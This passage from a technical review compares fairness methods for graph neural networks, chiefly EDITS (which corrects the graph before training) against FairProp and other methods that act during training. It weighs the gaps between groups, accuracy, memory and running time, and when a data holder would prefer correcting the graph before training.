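Some of the averages are doubtful. The benchmark lists EDITS's ΔSP on German as 0.18 ± 1.78 points, but three non-negative gaps that average 0.18 can't have a standard deviation that large. The gap may have favoured men in some runs and women in others, so that the differences cancelled out in the average.

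Dong and colleagues also measured how much better each model performs for one group than for the other. On Credit, EDITS halved ΔSP, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, but widened the performance gap from 4.6 points with the uncorrected GCN to 11.6.

Song and Palanisamy's rerun also included FairGNN and NIFTY. EDITS had the lowest ΔSP of the three methods in six of the nine combinations of dataset and GNN. Compared with no correction, ΔSP rose in one combination with EDITS, three with FairGNN and four with NIFTY. These older methods therefore have no clear advantage over pre-processing. Neo and colleagues also got discouraging results when they added three kinds of fairness penalty to the training of anomaly detectors. Smaller gaps between groups mostly came with lower accuracy, and no combination of detector and penalty did well on both.

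Newer methods that act during training may be stronger. *FairProp* introduces one that corrects the representations after every round of propagation. It shifts all members of a group by the same amount, so that both groups have the same average representation. On Pokec-n, this reduced ΔSP from 6.6 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 67.3%. On Pokec-z, ΔSP fell from 5.2 to 0.7 points, and accuracy again fell by 0.4 points. The main comparison for this task leaves out EDITS, but *FairProp* does compare the two methods on link prediction. It reports running these tests twenty times.

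| Network | AUC, EDITS | AUC, FairProp | Parity gap, EDITS | Parity gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.5% | 89.7% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Citeseer | 87.9% | 87.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| PubMed | 96.6% | 94.2% | 2.8 | 0.3 |

FairProp was fairer on all three networks, but EDITS was slightly more accurate, so the better method depends on how much a small remaining fairness gap matters.

FairProp corrects the last representation before the model makes its prediction. If the final step is linear, as it is when the model predicts a number rather than a category, equal average representations guarantee equal average predictions. A data holder can't offer this guarantee, because a later model can turn a small difference in the data into a large difference in predictions. However, FairProp needs each person's group to make a prediction, so two people with identical records and neighbours can get different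 predictions because they belong to different groups. Some laws would prohibit this, and many customers would object to it.

Tests on predicting numbers also favour methods designed for that purpose. On Pokec-n, the difference between the groups' average predictions was 0.152 with an uncorrected model, 0.020 with EDITS and zero with FairProp. But EDITS's average error was 0.586, compared with 0.199 for each of the other two. The corrected graph may not have caused this larger error, since some methods that the researchers adapted from classification had equally large errors. On German, EDITS's error was 0.414, close to the uncorrected model's 0.404 and lower than FairProp's 0.481.

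Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, report an even worse result. When they predicted basketball players' playing time, the mean squared error was 746 for EDITS and between 0.15 and 1.64 for the other methods. A gap this large looks more like a failed run than a sign of lost information, but it shows at least that a graph corrected by EDITS doesn't reliably work with whatever model is trained on it.

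### Memory and running time

EDITS often runs out of memory on large networks. In the 2024 benchmark, it did so on both Pokec datasets and on two co-authorship networks, with 39,424 and 129,726 researchers. EDITS uses a table of all pairs of people. At four bytes per entry, this table takes 3.6 GB for Credit, 18 GB for Pokec-z and 67 GB for the largest network, and training needs several tables of the same size. The graphics cards that Dong and colleagues list have 48 GB. Among methods that act during training, FairVGNN also ran out of memory on both co-authorship networks and FairGNN on the larger one, but NIFTY ran on all seven datasets.

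Park and Lim left EDITS out of their Pokec tests because it needed more memory than they had, but the FairProp paper reports results for EDITS on both Pokec datasets.

EDITS failed on Reddit for a different reason. The network has 9,892 users, which is small enough for EDITS to process, but Neo and colleagues report that the corrected graph would have needed about 97 million new edges. If each edge is counted once in each direction, 97.8 million edges are possible. EDITS would have linked nearly every user to every other user, and message passing would have given each user almost the same mixture of neighbours. The threshold that decides which new edges to keep was probably unsuitable for this network. A data holder can detect this kind of failure by counting the edges before publishing the graph.

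EDITS is also slow. In the benchmark's tests on Credit, it reduced speed more than any other method aimed at fairness between groups. FairProp's correction takes much less computation because the work in each round grows with the number of people and edges, which total about 950,000 on Pokec-z. EDITS has to handle billions of pairs on the same data.

However, a data holder needs to correct a graph only once. If that takes ten hours and a correction during training adds one hour to each model, pre-processing saves time overall when users train more than ten models. Song and Palanisamy report that correcting German with MAPPING and training a GNN on it took less than 150 seconds in total for ten runs, and that FairGNN and NIFTY took 1.2 to 9.3 times as long. Their figures for EDITS exclude the correction itself. Training on its graphs took up to 6.4 times as long as training on MAPPING's, which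 they attribute to MAPPING changing more features and edges.

### Users who cannot change the model

Comparing EDITS with FairProp assumes that the user can choose between them. A small lender that buys a finished credit-scoring system may be able to supply its own data but not change how the system trains. This lender can only choose between a corrected graph and an uncorrected one, and the rerun of EDITS gives some reason to prefer the corrected graph. The Twitter results are a reason to measure the gaps afterwards, at least on a sample of people whose groups are known.

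Pre-processing also means fewer people need the group labels. FairGNN, NIFTY and FairProp all use sensitive attributes during training, so each developer who uses these methods needs at least some of the labels. With EDITS, which corrects the graph before training, only the data holder needs them.

Data holders can correct the graph, and developers can also add a correction during training. Neo and colleagues suggest combining corrected graphs with fairness penalties but leave it to future work. The closest test is the earlier comparison between FairSIN-F and the full FairSIN method. With a GCN, the full method was fairer and more accurate on all three datasets, but it adds both an adversary and further feature corrections, so the improvement may not come from the adversary.

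A proper test would compare the same model trained in four ways: with no correction, with a corrected graph, with a correction during training, and with both. If both corrections remove the same information, the second may add little benefit for the extra work. Combining them can also be impossible, because a data holder may delete the group labels after correcting the graph, and most corrections during training require those labels.

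Dong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not yet seen fairness methods for graphs widely deployed, whether the methods act before or during training. They attributed this to a lack of comprehensive comparisons. The comparisons above all use stored research datasets, and none uses data from a bank, court or social network that adopted a corrected graph, so the effect on people's loans, bail or contacts remains unmeasured.
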